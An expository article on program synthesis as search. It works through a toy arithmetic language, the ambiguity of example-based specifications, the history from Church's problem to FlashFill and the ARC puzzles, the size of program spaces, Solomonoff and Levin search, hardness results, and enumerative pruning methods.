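# Program synthesis as search: how programs are found, and whether they are easier to understand than neural networks

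## Programs as answers to a search problem

In program synthesis, a person specifies what a program must do, and software called a synthesiser searches for code that does it. In their survey *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) characterise a synthesiser by the specification it accepts, the space of programs it searches and its search technique. An ordinary compiler doesn't need to search, because it starts from a complete program and translates it by fixed rules.

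The specification can also be a set of data. A synthesiser that finds a program reproducing the data has learned a model of them, and the program does the job that a neural network does in most machine learning today. But programs are hard to find, and it is not obvious that people can understand them more easily than neural networks.

### A small language and its trees

A program, for this purpose, is a description of a computation in a notation whose parts have fixed meanings. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, his course notes from MIT, counts even arithmetic as a programming language, since it can describe how to work out the tip on a restaurant bill, though not how to find the smallest number in a list. A language of about that size will serve for the examples from here on. An expression in it is the input x, the number 1, the number 2, a sum of two expressions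 or a product of two expressions:

E ::= x | 1 | 2 | E + E | E * E

Because E appears again on the right-hand side, expressions can nest to any depth. Both x*x+2 and (x+1)*(x+x*2) are programs in the language. The set of all programs in a language is its program space.

Synthesisers usually store a program as a syntax tree rather than a string of characters. The tree for x*x+2 has five nodes. The plus sign is at the root, and its two branches lead to the leaf 2 and to a times sign with two leaves, both x. The tree for x*(x+2) needs no brackets. It has the same five symbols, but the times sign is at the root and the plus sign is below it. Trees also suit a synthesiser that builds programs piece by piece, because it can swap one branch for another and still have a valid program.

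Practical synthesisers mostly work in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language whose building blocks a designer has chosen for one kind of task. A DSL for spreadsheets might cut and join pieces of text, and a DSL for picture puzzles might rotate, recolour and copy shapes. Gulwani and colleagues point out that the language must be rich enough to contain the programs people want but narrow enough to search.

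### What the specification leaves open

Some specifications cover every possible input. For a function f that returns the larger of two numbers, a logical formula can require that, for all x and y, f(x, y) is at least x, is at least y, and equals one of them. A program that satisfies the formula is correct, and a proof can establish that it does. But complete formulas are hard to write. Gulwani and colleagues observe that, for many tasks, the formula looks as complicated to the user as the program itself.

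Input-output examples are much easier to supply, but they don't specify the output for any other input. Gulwani and colleagues describe a spreadsheet user who wants "John Smith" turned into "Smith, J." In the language of FlashFill, a tool in Microsoft Excel, millions of programs may fit that one example. A program that prints "Smith, J." whatever the cell contains would also fit.

The same thing happens in the toy language, where one can check every step. If the examples are 1→3 and 2→6, the programs x*x+2 and x+x+x both fit. Every program in this language computes a polynomial whose coefficients are non-negative whole numbers. Since the output at x = 1 is 3, the coefficients add up to 3, so the polynomial is a sum of three powers of x (counting 1 as the zeroth power). At x = 2 these become three powers of 2 that must add up to 6, and only 2+2+2 and 4+1+1 do. The two examples therefore leave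 exactly two functions, 3x and x²+2, though each can be written in infinitely many ways, such as (1+2)*x for x+x+x. A third example, 3→11, rules out 3x, which gives 9, so every program that still fits computes x²+2.

Until the third example arrives, the synthesiser needs a ranking to choose between programs that fit equally well. The most common rule is to prefer the shortest program, but here x*x+2 and x+x+x tie at five nodes, and no smaller tree fits. Ten of the twelve five-node trees that fit the two examples compute 3x, so picking among them at random would usually return the wrong program for a user who had the square in mind. Any ranking is a guess about what users tend to want, and it has to draw on information outside the examples, such as programs that solved earlier tasks. The synthesiser can also ask the user for another example.

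Solar-Lezama splits synthesis from examples into two problems: how to find a program that matches the observations, and how to know that it is the intended program. The choice of language affects both. He describes a small domain-specific language (DSL) for lists, with sorting, joining, cutting and recursion, and gives a single example with the numbers 1 to 8 as input and the numbers 8 to 1 as output. Infinitely many Python programs fit this example, but the shortest program that fits in his DSL is the correct one, which reverses any list. He adds that the programs that fit must still be ranked, even in a well-chosen language.

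If the toy language also had subtraction, adding (x-1)*(x-2)*(x-(1+2)) to x*x+2 would give a program that still fits all three examples, because the added product is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At x = 4 the new program would return 24 instead of 18. A similar product can be built for any finite list of examples, so in the larger language no list, however long, would determine which function was intended.

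### A fitted program and a fitted neural network

A neural network can learn from the same three examples by a different procedure. A network is a formula of fixed shape with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In the smallest case, the formula is w*x+b. Training on 1→3 and 2→6 gives w = 3 and b = 0. No straight line fits all three examples once 3→11 is added. The weights with the smallest squared error are then w = 4 and b = -4/3, which give an output two thirds too high for the middle example.

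A larger network can fit all three points. Its output for x = 10 then depends on its architecture and on where training happened to start and stop, whereas x*x+2 returns 102. The examples alone don't favor either answer. The program's answer comes from the decision to allow only sums and products, so it is reliable only to the extent that this restriction suits the problem.

The synthesiser searches over structures by choosing which operation goes at each node. It can't move gradually from one operation to another, because there is no halfway point between a plus sign and a times sign. Training a network leaves the structure alone and adjusts the numbers. According to Solar-Lezama, machine learning researchers have tended to pick a very expressive space, such as neural networks, and then worry about overfitting, while researchers working on synthesis from examples put more effort into designing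 the space to exclude unreasonable solutions.

Program synthesis produces a line of code, while training a neural network produces a table of weights. People hope that the code will be readable because its parts have meanings the reader already knows, and because the reader can trace it by hand on a new input. Gulwani and colleagues call programs more interpretable when they come from a grammar the user supplied. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe the reasoning of their 2026 puzzle solver, which contains no neural network, as "100% human-readable".

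### From Church's problem to the spreadsheet

The idea of program synthesis dates back to at least 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church, at a summer institute on logic at Cornell University, asked for a method that would construct a circuit satisfying a mathematical statement of requirements. Some researchers still call program synthesis "Church's problem".

In 1969 Cordell Green made program construction a task for automatic theorem provers, and Richard Waldinger worked on the same approach that year. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) gives the general form of the specification as ∀x ∃z R(x, z), which means that for every input x there is an output z related to it by R. A constructive proof of this statement has to show how to obtain z from x, and that method is the program. In the earlier example of finding the larger of two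 numbers, the proof splits into two cases. If x ≤ y, then y meets the requirements, and otherwise x does. This split becomes the conditional "if x ≤ y then y else x" in the code. Similarly, a proof by induction yields a program that calls itself.

This approach, which became known as deductive synthesis, guarantees that the program is correct. But it requires a complete formula, which users find hard to write, and the prover may run forever without finding a proof. During the 1970s other researchers therefore tried to work from examples, an approach called inductive synthesis or inductive programming. Phillip Summers derived Lisp programs with loops from a handful of input-output pairs by looking for a recurring pattern. David Smith's system Pygmalion recorded what a user did on the screen and replayed it on new material. Such a recording carries more information than an input-output pair.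 Countless functions fit the example 6→720, but the trace 6*(5*(4*(3*(2*1)))) strongly suggests the factorial function.

Solar-Lezama considers Summers's algorithm important but brittle, and says Pygmalion relied heavily on metaphor and did little to address how to generalise. Another branch, inductive logic programming, learned logical rules from examples and background knowledge. It had some encouraging results with recursive programs such as sorting routines, then moved towards finding patterns in databases when progress on recursion slowed. Meanwhile, much of the interest in AI had shifted to learning from large amounts of noisy data. A revival in the 1990s also faded, and in 2009 Tessa Lau, who had led much of it, published an article on why such systems fail.

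FlashFill brought programming by example to ordinary spreadsheet users in the 2010s. The user types the desired result next to one or two entries, and Excel fills in the rest of the column. Solar-Lezama dates the modern wave of program synthesis from FlashFill. Its success is not evidence about whether synthesised programs are readable. Gulwani and colleagues note that a synthesiser for one-off spreadsheet jobs can hide its program, since the user judges the filled-in cells.

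### The ARC puzzles

Much recent work on synthesis from examples uses a single family of puzzles as its test. François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five, in which a hidden rule has turned the first grid into the second. The solver then receives a new input grid, sometimes more than one, and must produce the output. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes the rules of three puzzles, which in slightly different words are these:

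- Shift every object one cell to the right, except for its bottom and right edges.
- Shrink the big object and give it the colour of the scattered dots.
- Extend the green line until it meets the red one, turning wherever it hits a wall.

The solver must choose the output grid's height and width as well as its contents, and a single wrong cell counts as failure. Chollet originally allowed three tries per test grid. The current rules for ARC-AGI-2, set out in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), allow two. Each puzzle's score is the share of its test grids that the solver gets right, and the overall score is the average across puzzles.

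ARC is programming by example with pictures, and Chollet recommended that researchers approach it that way. He sketched a solver that would use a domain-specific language for grids to generate programs that reproduce the demonstration pairs, rank them by simplicity or likelihood, and run the top three for its three tries. He did not expect the simplest program that fit the pairs to be reliably the right one.

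The first public contest, in 2020, supported the connection but also showed that brute-force program search could solve many of the puzzles. The winner solved 20% of the private puzzles, and the entrants together solved 49%, mostly by this method, according to *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025). The successor, ARC-AGI-2, therefore kept the format but changed the puzzles. Its evaluation sets no longer contain any puzzle that an entrant solved in 2020, according to the *ARC-AGI-2* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests. New puzzles combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. In one of them, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape.

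ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each: a public one, a private one, and a "semi-private" one, part of which outside companies may have seen when the foundation tested their models. At least two people solved each evaluation puzzle within two attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its next benchmark, reports that people took an average of about 30 seconds per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and 5 minutes on ARC-AGI-2, although Chollet and colleagues had reported 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2. A percentage score means little without the version and the set, because their difficulty varies. On ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation puzzles have generally proved easier than the private ones.

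AI systems now score highly on both versions. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning contest score on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. One strong 2026 entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), still follows the outline of Chollet's sketch but replaces the hand-built generator with a language model. It used several agents to write and test transformation programs for each puzzle, and scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard.

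## Why the space of programs is hard to search

The space of programs is infinite when expressions can nest, so a synthesiser only ever searches fairly short programs. Even the number of these grows very fast as the maximum length increases, and for the toy language we can calculate exactly how fast.

### Counting the toy language

An expression with n leaves has n-1 operators, because each operator joins two branches into one. Every leaf is x, 1 or 2, which gives 3^n ways to fill the leaves. Every operator is + or *, which gives 2^(n-1) ways to choose the operators. That leaves the shape of the tree. Four leaves, for example, can split 1+3, 2+2 or 3+1 between the two main branches. Three leaves allow two shapes, and one or two leaves allow only one, so four leaves allow 2+1+2 = 5. These numbers of shapes are the Catalan numbers, with Catalan(k) = (2k)!/(k!·(k+1)!), and the number of expressions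 with n leaves is

Catalan(n-1) · 3^n · 2^(n-1)

| Leaves | Tree shapes | Leaf choices | Operator choices | Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 4 | 216 |
| 4 | 5 | 81 | 8 | 3,240 |
| 5 | 14 | 243 | 16 | 54,432 |
| 6 | 42 | 729 | 32 | 979,776 |

A computer can check all 216 expressions with three leaves, the five-node trees of the earlier example, almost immediately. There are about 147 billion expressions with ten leaves and about 3.2·10^24 with twenty. At a million expressions per second, checking the ten-leaf ones would take 41 hours and the twenty-leaf ones about 100 billion years.

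A richer language keeps all these expressions and adds more. Adding subtraction alone would raise the number of expressions with six leaves from 979,776 to 7,440,174. The number of programs also grows exponentially in languages without trees. If a program is a plain list of n instructions, each chosen from k possibilities, there are k^n programs. Gulwani and colleagues report that in 2017 the best tools for finding shorter versions of existing code could handle a space of 10^79 programs. An expert's implementation of MD5, a routine that computes a short fingerprint of a file, lies in a space of 10^5943.

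### Solomonoff's prior

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a probability. He assigned probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the programs that print them on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In the usual modern form, a program of l bits has the weight 2^(-l), and the probability of some data is the total weight of all programs that print it.

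The weights must add up to at most 1. If every string of bits counted as a program, they would add up to more, because there are 2^l strings of length l and each length would contribute a total of 1. The usual solution is to allow only a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, their weights then add up to at most 1.

The same rule works in the toy language. If the operator comes first, x*x+2 becomes + * x x 2, and a reader can tell where the expression ends. At three bits per symbol, this program is 15 bits long and has a weight of 1/32,768. Ten of the twelve five-node programs that fit 1→3 and 2→6 compute 3x, so at this length 3x has five times the prior weight of x²+2. A function has more weight if many programs compute it, as well as if one of them is short.

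In the toy language, anyone can compute these sums as accurately as they like, because every expression finishes. A universal machine also runs programs with loops, and some of them never stop. To find the exact probability of some data, one would have to know which of the programs still running will eventually print it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. If such an algorithm existed, one could write a program that applies it to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, which would make the prediction wrong.

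Each universal machine has its own Solomonoff prior, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that none of them is computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that the probability can still be approximated from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints the data. The total never exceeds the true probability, but nobody can tell how far below it is. The guarantee is weaker for the normalised prior, whose probabilities add up to exactly 1, because its estimates converge but any single step may make them less accurate.

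### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search procedure that uses the same weights but never has to wait for a program to finish. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, explains it with a simpler case. Someone who has two methods for a problem and doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster method alone. Levin's search does the same with all programs at once and gives a program of l bits the fraction 2^(-l) of the computing time, so programs that never stop use up only their own share.

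A program may also stop with a wrong answer, so the search has to check every output. Hutter (2002) notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the method is therefore effective only where outputs can be checked quickly. Synthesis from examples allows a fast check, because the search can run each candidate on the given inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

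*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version of Levin search for an ordinary computer that works in phases. Phase k has a budget of T = 2^k steps and runs each program of length l ≤ k bits for T·2^(-l) steps. If no program succeeds, the next phase doubles the budget and starts again. By the Kraft inequality, no phase exceeds its budget. Since the budget doubles each time, all the phases together take less than twice the budget of the last one.

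Suppose a correct program is 40 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, including the check. Its share reaches 1,000 steps when the total budget reaches 2^40·1,000, or about 1.1·10^15. In the phased version, this happens in phase 50, where the program gets 1,024 steps. By then the whole search has taken at most 2.3·10^15 steps, or up to 26 days at a billion steps per second. In general, the search finds a program of l bits that runs for t steps within a small multiple of 2^l·t steps.

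In the three-bit code above, forty bits is only enough for an expression with seven leaves. Each additional bit doubles the search time, so a 60-bit program that also ran for 1,000 steps could take more than 36,000 years to find.

Levin's search is nevertheless optimal up to a constant factor. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the theorem as T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A)·T_A(x). Here A is any method for solving a class of problems, ℓ(A) is its length in bits, and T_A(x) and T_U(x) are the times that A and the universal search need for the instance x. The factor 2^ℓ(A) doesn't depend on x, so however hard the instances become, the universal search is slower than the best specialised method by at most a fixed ratio, even if nobody has discovered that method yet. But if the best method is a 10-kilobyte program, it is 80,000 bits long, and the factor has more than 24,000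 digits.

Hutter reduced the factor to 5. His procedure searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and spends most of its time running the best program it has found so far. But it also adds a fixed amount of running time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Hutter calls the bounds on such constants "tremendous".

Levin doubts that the constants have to be so large. In a 2021 talk, published as *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet prove theorems, so they must contain some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He admits that this is only a feeling. It is still an open mathematical question whether every algorithm for a complete search problem (one to which all other search problems reduce) can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of instances. Human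 success is weak evidence about a search that starts from nothing, because mathematicians have years of training before they attempt a new theorem.

Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that machines should build on earlier work in the same way. As Chedid describes the idea, a new program could be shorter if it referred to stored solutions of related problems instead of spelling them out. According to Achille and Soatto, the largest speed-up that past data can bring, counted in doublings, equals the number of bits of information that the data share with the solution. If past tasks cut the 40-bit program to 25 bits, the search would be 2^15, or about 33,000, times faster.

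### Undecidable and NP-hard problems

Levin's search finds a solution if there is one, but it never stops if there is none. Suppose a user of the toy language gives the examples 1→1 and 2→3. The first example means that the coefficients of the polynomial must add up to 1, so it is a single power of x, and its output at x = 2 must be a power of two. Since 3 isn't a power of two, no program fits both examples. A synthesiser that only tries programs would keep trying longer expressions forever.

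*Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020) automates arguments of this kind. Its tool computes a set containing every output the language's programs can produce on the examples, then checks whether the desired outputs are in it. The tool proved that 70 of 132 benchmark problems have no solution. If the programs use only linear arithmetic on whole numbers, with or without conditionals, and the list of examples is finite, the method can always determine whether a solution exists.

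No method can do so in general. In syntax-guided synthesis, a standard form of the problem, the user supplies a logical formula and a grammar. The synthesiser must find an expression from the grammar that makes the formula true for all inputs, or report that none exists. Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues (2015), in *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?*, proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, for several common kinds of formula:

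- formulas with uninterpreted functions, about which one may assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs
- formulas about arrays
- formulas about strings of bits, if programs can join strings end to end.

The problem is decidable if all values come from one fixed finite set and the grammar generates syntax trees, because there are then only finitely many functions. Even so, there are 2^2048 functions from one byte to one byte, a 617-digit number. Using a narrower language doesn't always help. For bit strings, Caulfield and colleagues found that the problem is decidable when the grammar allows every operation on strings of fixed width, but undecidable when the user may supply any grammar.

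When the specification is a finite list of consistent examples, a rich language always has a program that fits, because a table can list each input with its output. The harder question is whether a shorter program also fits. The halting problem arises again here, because a short candidate that is still running may be in an endless loop or may be about to print the right answer. Practical synthesisers set a time limit, so they sometimes throw away a slow but correct program.

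Without loops, every candidate program finishes running, but finding the best one can still be hard. In symbolic regression, the program is a mathematical formula and the specification is a set of data. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that it is NP-hard to find the formula with the smallest error on the data among all formulas built from a given set of functions and variables. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, but most computer scientists expect that none exists.

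The proof that symbolic regression is NP-hard starts from the puzzle of whether a target number can be reached by adding given numbers, with repeats allowed. With 6, 10 and 15, one can reach 31, which is 6+10+15, but not 29. The puzzle for 29 becomes a regression problem with a single data point, whose inputs are 6, 10 and 15 and whose desired output is 29, and with addition as the only allowed operation. Some formula fits the point exactly if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for symbolic regression would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, including those with many long numbers, and these puzzles are known to be as hard as any problem in NP.

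The theorem also holds if formulas may contain arbitrary constants, because a second data point of all zeros forces the constant to be zero. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, reached the same conclusion with a different method, starting from a hard problem about connecting points in a graph.

Virgolin and Pissis put no penalty on long formulas. Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) dealt with program length directly and settled a question open since 1991. He proved that it is NP-hard, under randomized reductions, to distinguish data that some fast program of s bits labels entirely correctly from data on which no program of s bits, or even a somewhat longer one, does noticeably better than a coin toss. Finding some rule that fits his data is easy, since it only takes solving linear equations, but deciding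 whether a short program fits is hard.

### Why near misses give little guidance

A search through a huge space can still be quick if the score of each attempt shows which way to go, but the scores of programs often don't. Suppose the correct program is x*x+2 and the examples are 1→3, 2→6 and 3→11. Changing the final 2 to a 1 gives 2, 5 and 10, and changing the plus sign to a times sign gives 2, 8 and 18, so both programs fail every example despite being one symbol away from the correct one. Yet x+x+x, which computes a different kind of function, gets two of the three right.

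A synthesiser that scores programs by how many examples they get right and changes one symbol at a time would get stuck at x+x+x. Reaching the answer takes two changes, turning one plus sign into a times sign and one x into a 2. Either change alone lowers the score from two correct examples to one, and every other single change lowers it to one or zero.

A finer score can help. If the synthesiser adds up squared errors instead, x+x+x scores 4, x*x+x scores 2 and x*x+2 scores 0, so a search can follow the falling score to the answer. But x*x+1 and x+x+x+1 both score 3, although the first is one symbol from the answer and the second's graph is a straight line. For other tasks, a finer score can mislead the search. A sorting routine with its comparison reversed turns 1, 3, 2, 4 into 4, 3, 2, 1 and gets every position wrong, while a program that returns the list unchanged gets two positions right.

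In the worst case, testing a candidate program shows only whether it passes, so each failure rules out just that candidate, as with a combination lock. If all candidates are equally likely to be correct, a search in any order has to try about half of them on average.

A program's operations, unlike a network's weights, have no gradient to show which small changes would lower the error. Some researchers therefore train a network first and then try to extract a program from it.

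New data can also rule out the whole program, as the third example rules out x+x+x. In a larger language, the program that replaces it may have nothing in common with it. A forum post, *What program structures enable efficient induction?*, raises this problem for Solomonoff's method and proposes building programs from loosely connected parts, so that only a few parts could be responsible for an error. The proposal is plausible, but the post reports no experiments.

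### Hard cases and ordinary tasks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no fast method solves all instances of an NP-hard problem, but the instances people care about may be easier. The regression proof uses one data point with as many variables as the puzzle requires, whereas a scientist looking for a law usually has many data points and few variables. The code-shortening tools of 2017 also suggest that the size of a search space doesn't alone determine how hard it is to search. No computer could try 10^79 programs one by one, so these tools must have ruled out nearly all of them without running them.

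Theorists haven't settled whether typical cases are easy. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) proves that NP contains problems that are hard on average if and only if one synthesis problem is hard on average: estimating, to within a certain factor, the length of the shortest program that fits most of the data. But "on average" here means over some collection of instances that a computer can generate quickly, which may look nothing like the tasks of spreadsheet users.

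Levin prefers to measure the difficulty of a single problem instance. For each program that produces the solution, he adds its length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and the smallest such sum is the difficulty. A 40-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps scores about 50, and the search for it takes about 2^50 steps. The score depends on the programming language, so a better language makes the same task easier.

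Good guesses about which programs are likely help in the same way. *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* (Fijalkow, Lagarde et al., 2021) considers a synthesiser that is given the probability of each program. On average, it needs the fewest tries if it tests programs from most to least probable, without repeats. In one of the paper's examples, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and this order finds the right program after two tries on average, even though the space is infinite.

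Practical synthesisers use four ways to avoid most of the space:

- They shrink it. Without the number 1, the toy language has 86,016 expressions with six leaves instead of 979,776, although it can then no longer express x+1.
- They discard duplicates. The twelve five-node programs that fit 1→3 and 2→6 give the same outputs on both inputs, so until a third example arrives a synthesiser can keep one and drop the rest.
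- They order the search, so that likely programs come first. The estimates can come from program length, from a neural network or from a language model.
- They reuse parts. If x*x gets a name of its own and counts as a leaf, x*x*x*x+2 shrinks from five leaves to three. The extra name makes the language larger, but it still has only 512 expressions with three leaves, against 54,432 with five leaves in the old one.

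## Enumerating programs and pruning the space

Enumerative search tries programs in a fixed order, usually from short to long, and stops at the first one that fits the specification. Because the number of programs grows so fast with length, most research on enumeration is about how to skip some of them, either because they duplicate earlier ones or because no program of their form can succeed.

### Building larger programs from smaller ones

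Bottom-up enumeration starts with the leaves of the syntax tree. Ameen and Lelis (2023), in *Program Synthesis with Best-First Bottom-Up Search*, present it as a loop around a store of programs, which is empty at first:

1. Generate every program of the current size. At size 1, these are the inputs and the constants. At larger sizes, take each operation in the language and fill its arguments with programs from the store.
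2. Run each new program on all the example inputs, and return it if the outputs are the desired ones.
3. Discard the new program if a stored program gives the same outputs on all the inputs. Otherwise store it.
4. Increase the size by one and repeat.

Two programs are observationally equivalent if they produce the same outputs on all the given inputs. Step 3 keeps only one program for each behaviour, and it is always one of the shortest, because the search reaches shorter programs first.

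In the toy language, with the examples 1→3, 2→6 and 3→11, the leaf x gives the outputs 1, 2, 3, the leaf 1 gives 1, 1, 1, and the leaf 2 gives 2, 2, 2. Of the 18 expressions with two leaves, only six give new outputs: x+x, x+1, x+2, 1+2, 2+2 and x*x. The other twelve are duplicates. For example, x*1 repeats x, 1+1 repeats 2, and x*2 repeats x+x.

A three-leaf expression joins a single leaf to a two-leaf expression, on the left or the right, with a plus or a times sign. With six two-leaf expressions in the store, that makes 3·6·2·2 = 72 candidates instead of 216. One of them is x*x+2, which gives 3, 6, 11 and ends the search. If the search continued anyway, the savings would grow:

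| Leaves | All expressions | Candidates after pruning | New behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 216 | 72 | 16 |
| 4 | 3,240 | 264 | 50 |

At five leaves there would be 984 candidates instead of 54,432. The search never builds the many larger programs that would have contained each discarded one.

The designer of a language can remove some duplicates in advance. Solar-Lezama gives a grammar for sums that allows only one way of bracketing, so four terms in a given order have one tree instead of five. But running the programs also catches coincidences that a designer is unlikely to anticipate, such as 2+2 equaling 2*2.

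### When it is safe to discard duplicates

*Eco Search* (Matricon, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2024) explains why discarding equivalent programs ordinarily loses no solution, even when a discarded program could have been a useful part of a larger one. The output of a sum or product on an example depends only on the outputs of its two parts on that example, so replacing a part with a stored program that has the same outputs doesn't change the result. Repeating this from the leaves upwards turns any solution into one that uses only stored parts and is no longer than the original. The grammar must also allow the replacement in that position, so the search compares only programs of the same type.

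The argument no longer holds if more examples are added later. With only 1→3 and 2→6, the search may keep x+x+x and discard x*x+2, which is then unavailable when a third example is added. The simplest fix is to restart the search with all three inputs. Another is to keep one entry for each behaviour but record every way of producing it, so that the entry for outputs 3 and 6 lists both x+x plus x and x*x plus 2. *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes how to store these records in a data structure called a finite tree automaton.

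Side effects cause a different problem. Suppose two expressions both return 5, but one also adds 1 to a counter. Replacing one with the other may change what the rest of the program does, so the search would have to compare the counters as well as the outputs.

Variables inside loops are harder to handle. For example, a loop might go through a list and update a running value a, which starts at 0, to a+e, where e is the current element. A bottom-up search can't run the loop body a+e on its own, because neither variable has a value until the loop runs. In the second round, the value of a also depends on the body itself. Li and colleagues explain that earlier methods therefore mostly had to go through loop bodies one by one without discarding duplicates.

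Li and colleagues give an example in which the input is the list 1, 2, 4 and the desired output is 7. A loop updates a value a, which starts at 0, once for each list element e. The loop body a+e produces 1, then 3, then 7. The body a*2+1 ignores the list's elements but produces the same values, so the two are equivalent on this input. On the list 1, 2, 5, the first would return 8 and the second 7. Their method evaluates all programs up to some size together, records which values the variables take, and groups loop bodies by their outputs for those values. They built it into Arborist, a tool that records a user's actions while collecting data from a website and writes a program to continue the job. On 131 such tasks, Arborist solved more of the difficult ones than earlier tools did, and in less time.

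### Filling holes from the top

Top-down enumeration starts at the root of the tree and works with unfinished programs, in which □ marks a hole to be filled. In the toy language, the search begins with □ alone and replaces it with x, 1, 2, □+□ or □*□. It then picks an unfinished program, often one with few holes, and fills one of its holes in the same five ways. A program can run once it has no holes left.

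The advantage is that the search can sometimes reject an unfinished program along with every program that could be built from it. For □*□ to fit the same three examples, the two factors must multiply to 11 at x = 3. Since 11 is prime, one factor must equal 1 at that point. In this language, the only function that equals 1 at x = 3 is the constant 1, because every other expression gives a larger number. The other factor would then have to solve the whole task by itself, so it would be a shorter solution. The search can therefore drop every program with a times sign at the root, which is half of all programs with two or more leaves.

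That leaves □+□. If x goes in the left hole, the right one must give the desired outputs minus x, which are 2, 4 and 8. No expression does this, because 2x is the only function in the language that gives 2 and 4 for the first two inputs, and it gives 6 for the third. If 2 goes in the left hole, the right one must give 1, 4 and 9, which x*x does.

Types also let a search discard some programs before they are finished. In Solar-Lezama's small language for lists, a hole that needs a position in a list can be filled with the length of a list but not with a sorted list. A more detailed type can include a condition, such as "a list of length n". Gulwani and colleagues describe two systems, Myth and Synquid, that treat the specification as a type of this kind. An input-output example becomes the type of all functions that turn the input into the output. The rules for checking types then determine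 what each part of the program must satisfy. Synquid has repaired faulty rules about who may access which data, taking at most 100 seconds and usually less than one.

A bottom-up search can run every program it builds, so it can recognise duplicates by their outputs. Ameen and Lelis point out that a top-down search has to rely on weaker tests, because most of its programs are incomplete. But a top-down search can work out what a hole in an incomplete program has to produce, whereas a bottom-up search builds expressions such as 1+2 and 2+2 without any indication that they will be useful.

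Some synthesisers combine the two, searching forwards from the inputs and backwards from the desired outputs until the searches meet. If a program takes eight steps and each step offers ten choices, a forward search has 10^8 sequences to check, but two searches of four steps have only 10^4 each. Gulwani and colleagues report that researchers have used this method for geometric constructions and for shortening machine code. The method requires reversible operations, such as addition in the toy example, which subtraction reverses.

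### FlashFill and version spaces

FlashFill relies on such reversals. *Neurosymbolic Models for Computer Graphics* (Ritchie, Guerrero and colleagues, 2023) calls it the first commercial application of program synthesis. FlashFill's programs build text by joining fixed strings and pieces cut from the input. A piece can start or end at a fixed position, such as the sixth character, or at a place described by its surroundings, such as the start of the second word. A program can also begin with conditions, so that it handles entries in different formats differently.

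Suppose the example is again "John Smith"→"Smith, J." To reverse the joining step, FlashFill has to account for every way of cutting the output into consecutive pieces. The output has nine characters, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to cut it. But these cuts use only 45 different stretches of the output, and FlashFill needs to work out how to produce each stretch only once. The comma must be a fixed string, since the input doesn't contain one. "Smith" could be a fixed string or a piece of the input. If it is a piece of the input, FlashFill works backwards again to find all the ways of describing where the piece starts and ends.

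As a result, a huge number of programs fit the examples. FlashFill stores them in a version space algebra, a data structure that represents a set of programs by their shared parts. If there are four ways to describe where "Smith" starts and three ways to describe where it ends, there are twelve programs for extracting it, but the structure stores only the seven descriptions. If a program had ten pieces with a hundred alternatives for each, the structure would store 1,000 alternatives to represent 100^10 = 10^20 programs. According to Gulwani and colleagues, that many programs can fit the examples in real tasks of this kind.

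If the user adds the example "Ada Lovelace"→"Lovelace, A.", FlashFill builds a second structure and intersects it with the first. This removes the fixed string "Smith" and the program that takes characters six to ten, which would return "ovela", but keeps the program that takes the second word. The time needed to intersect the structures depends on their size, not on the number of programs they represent.

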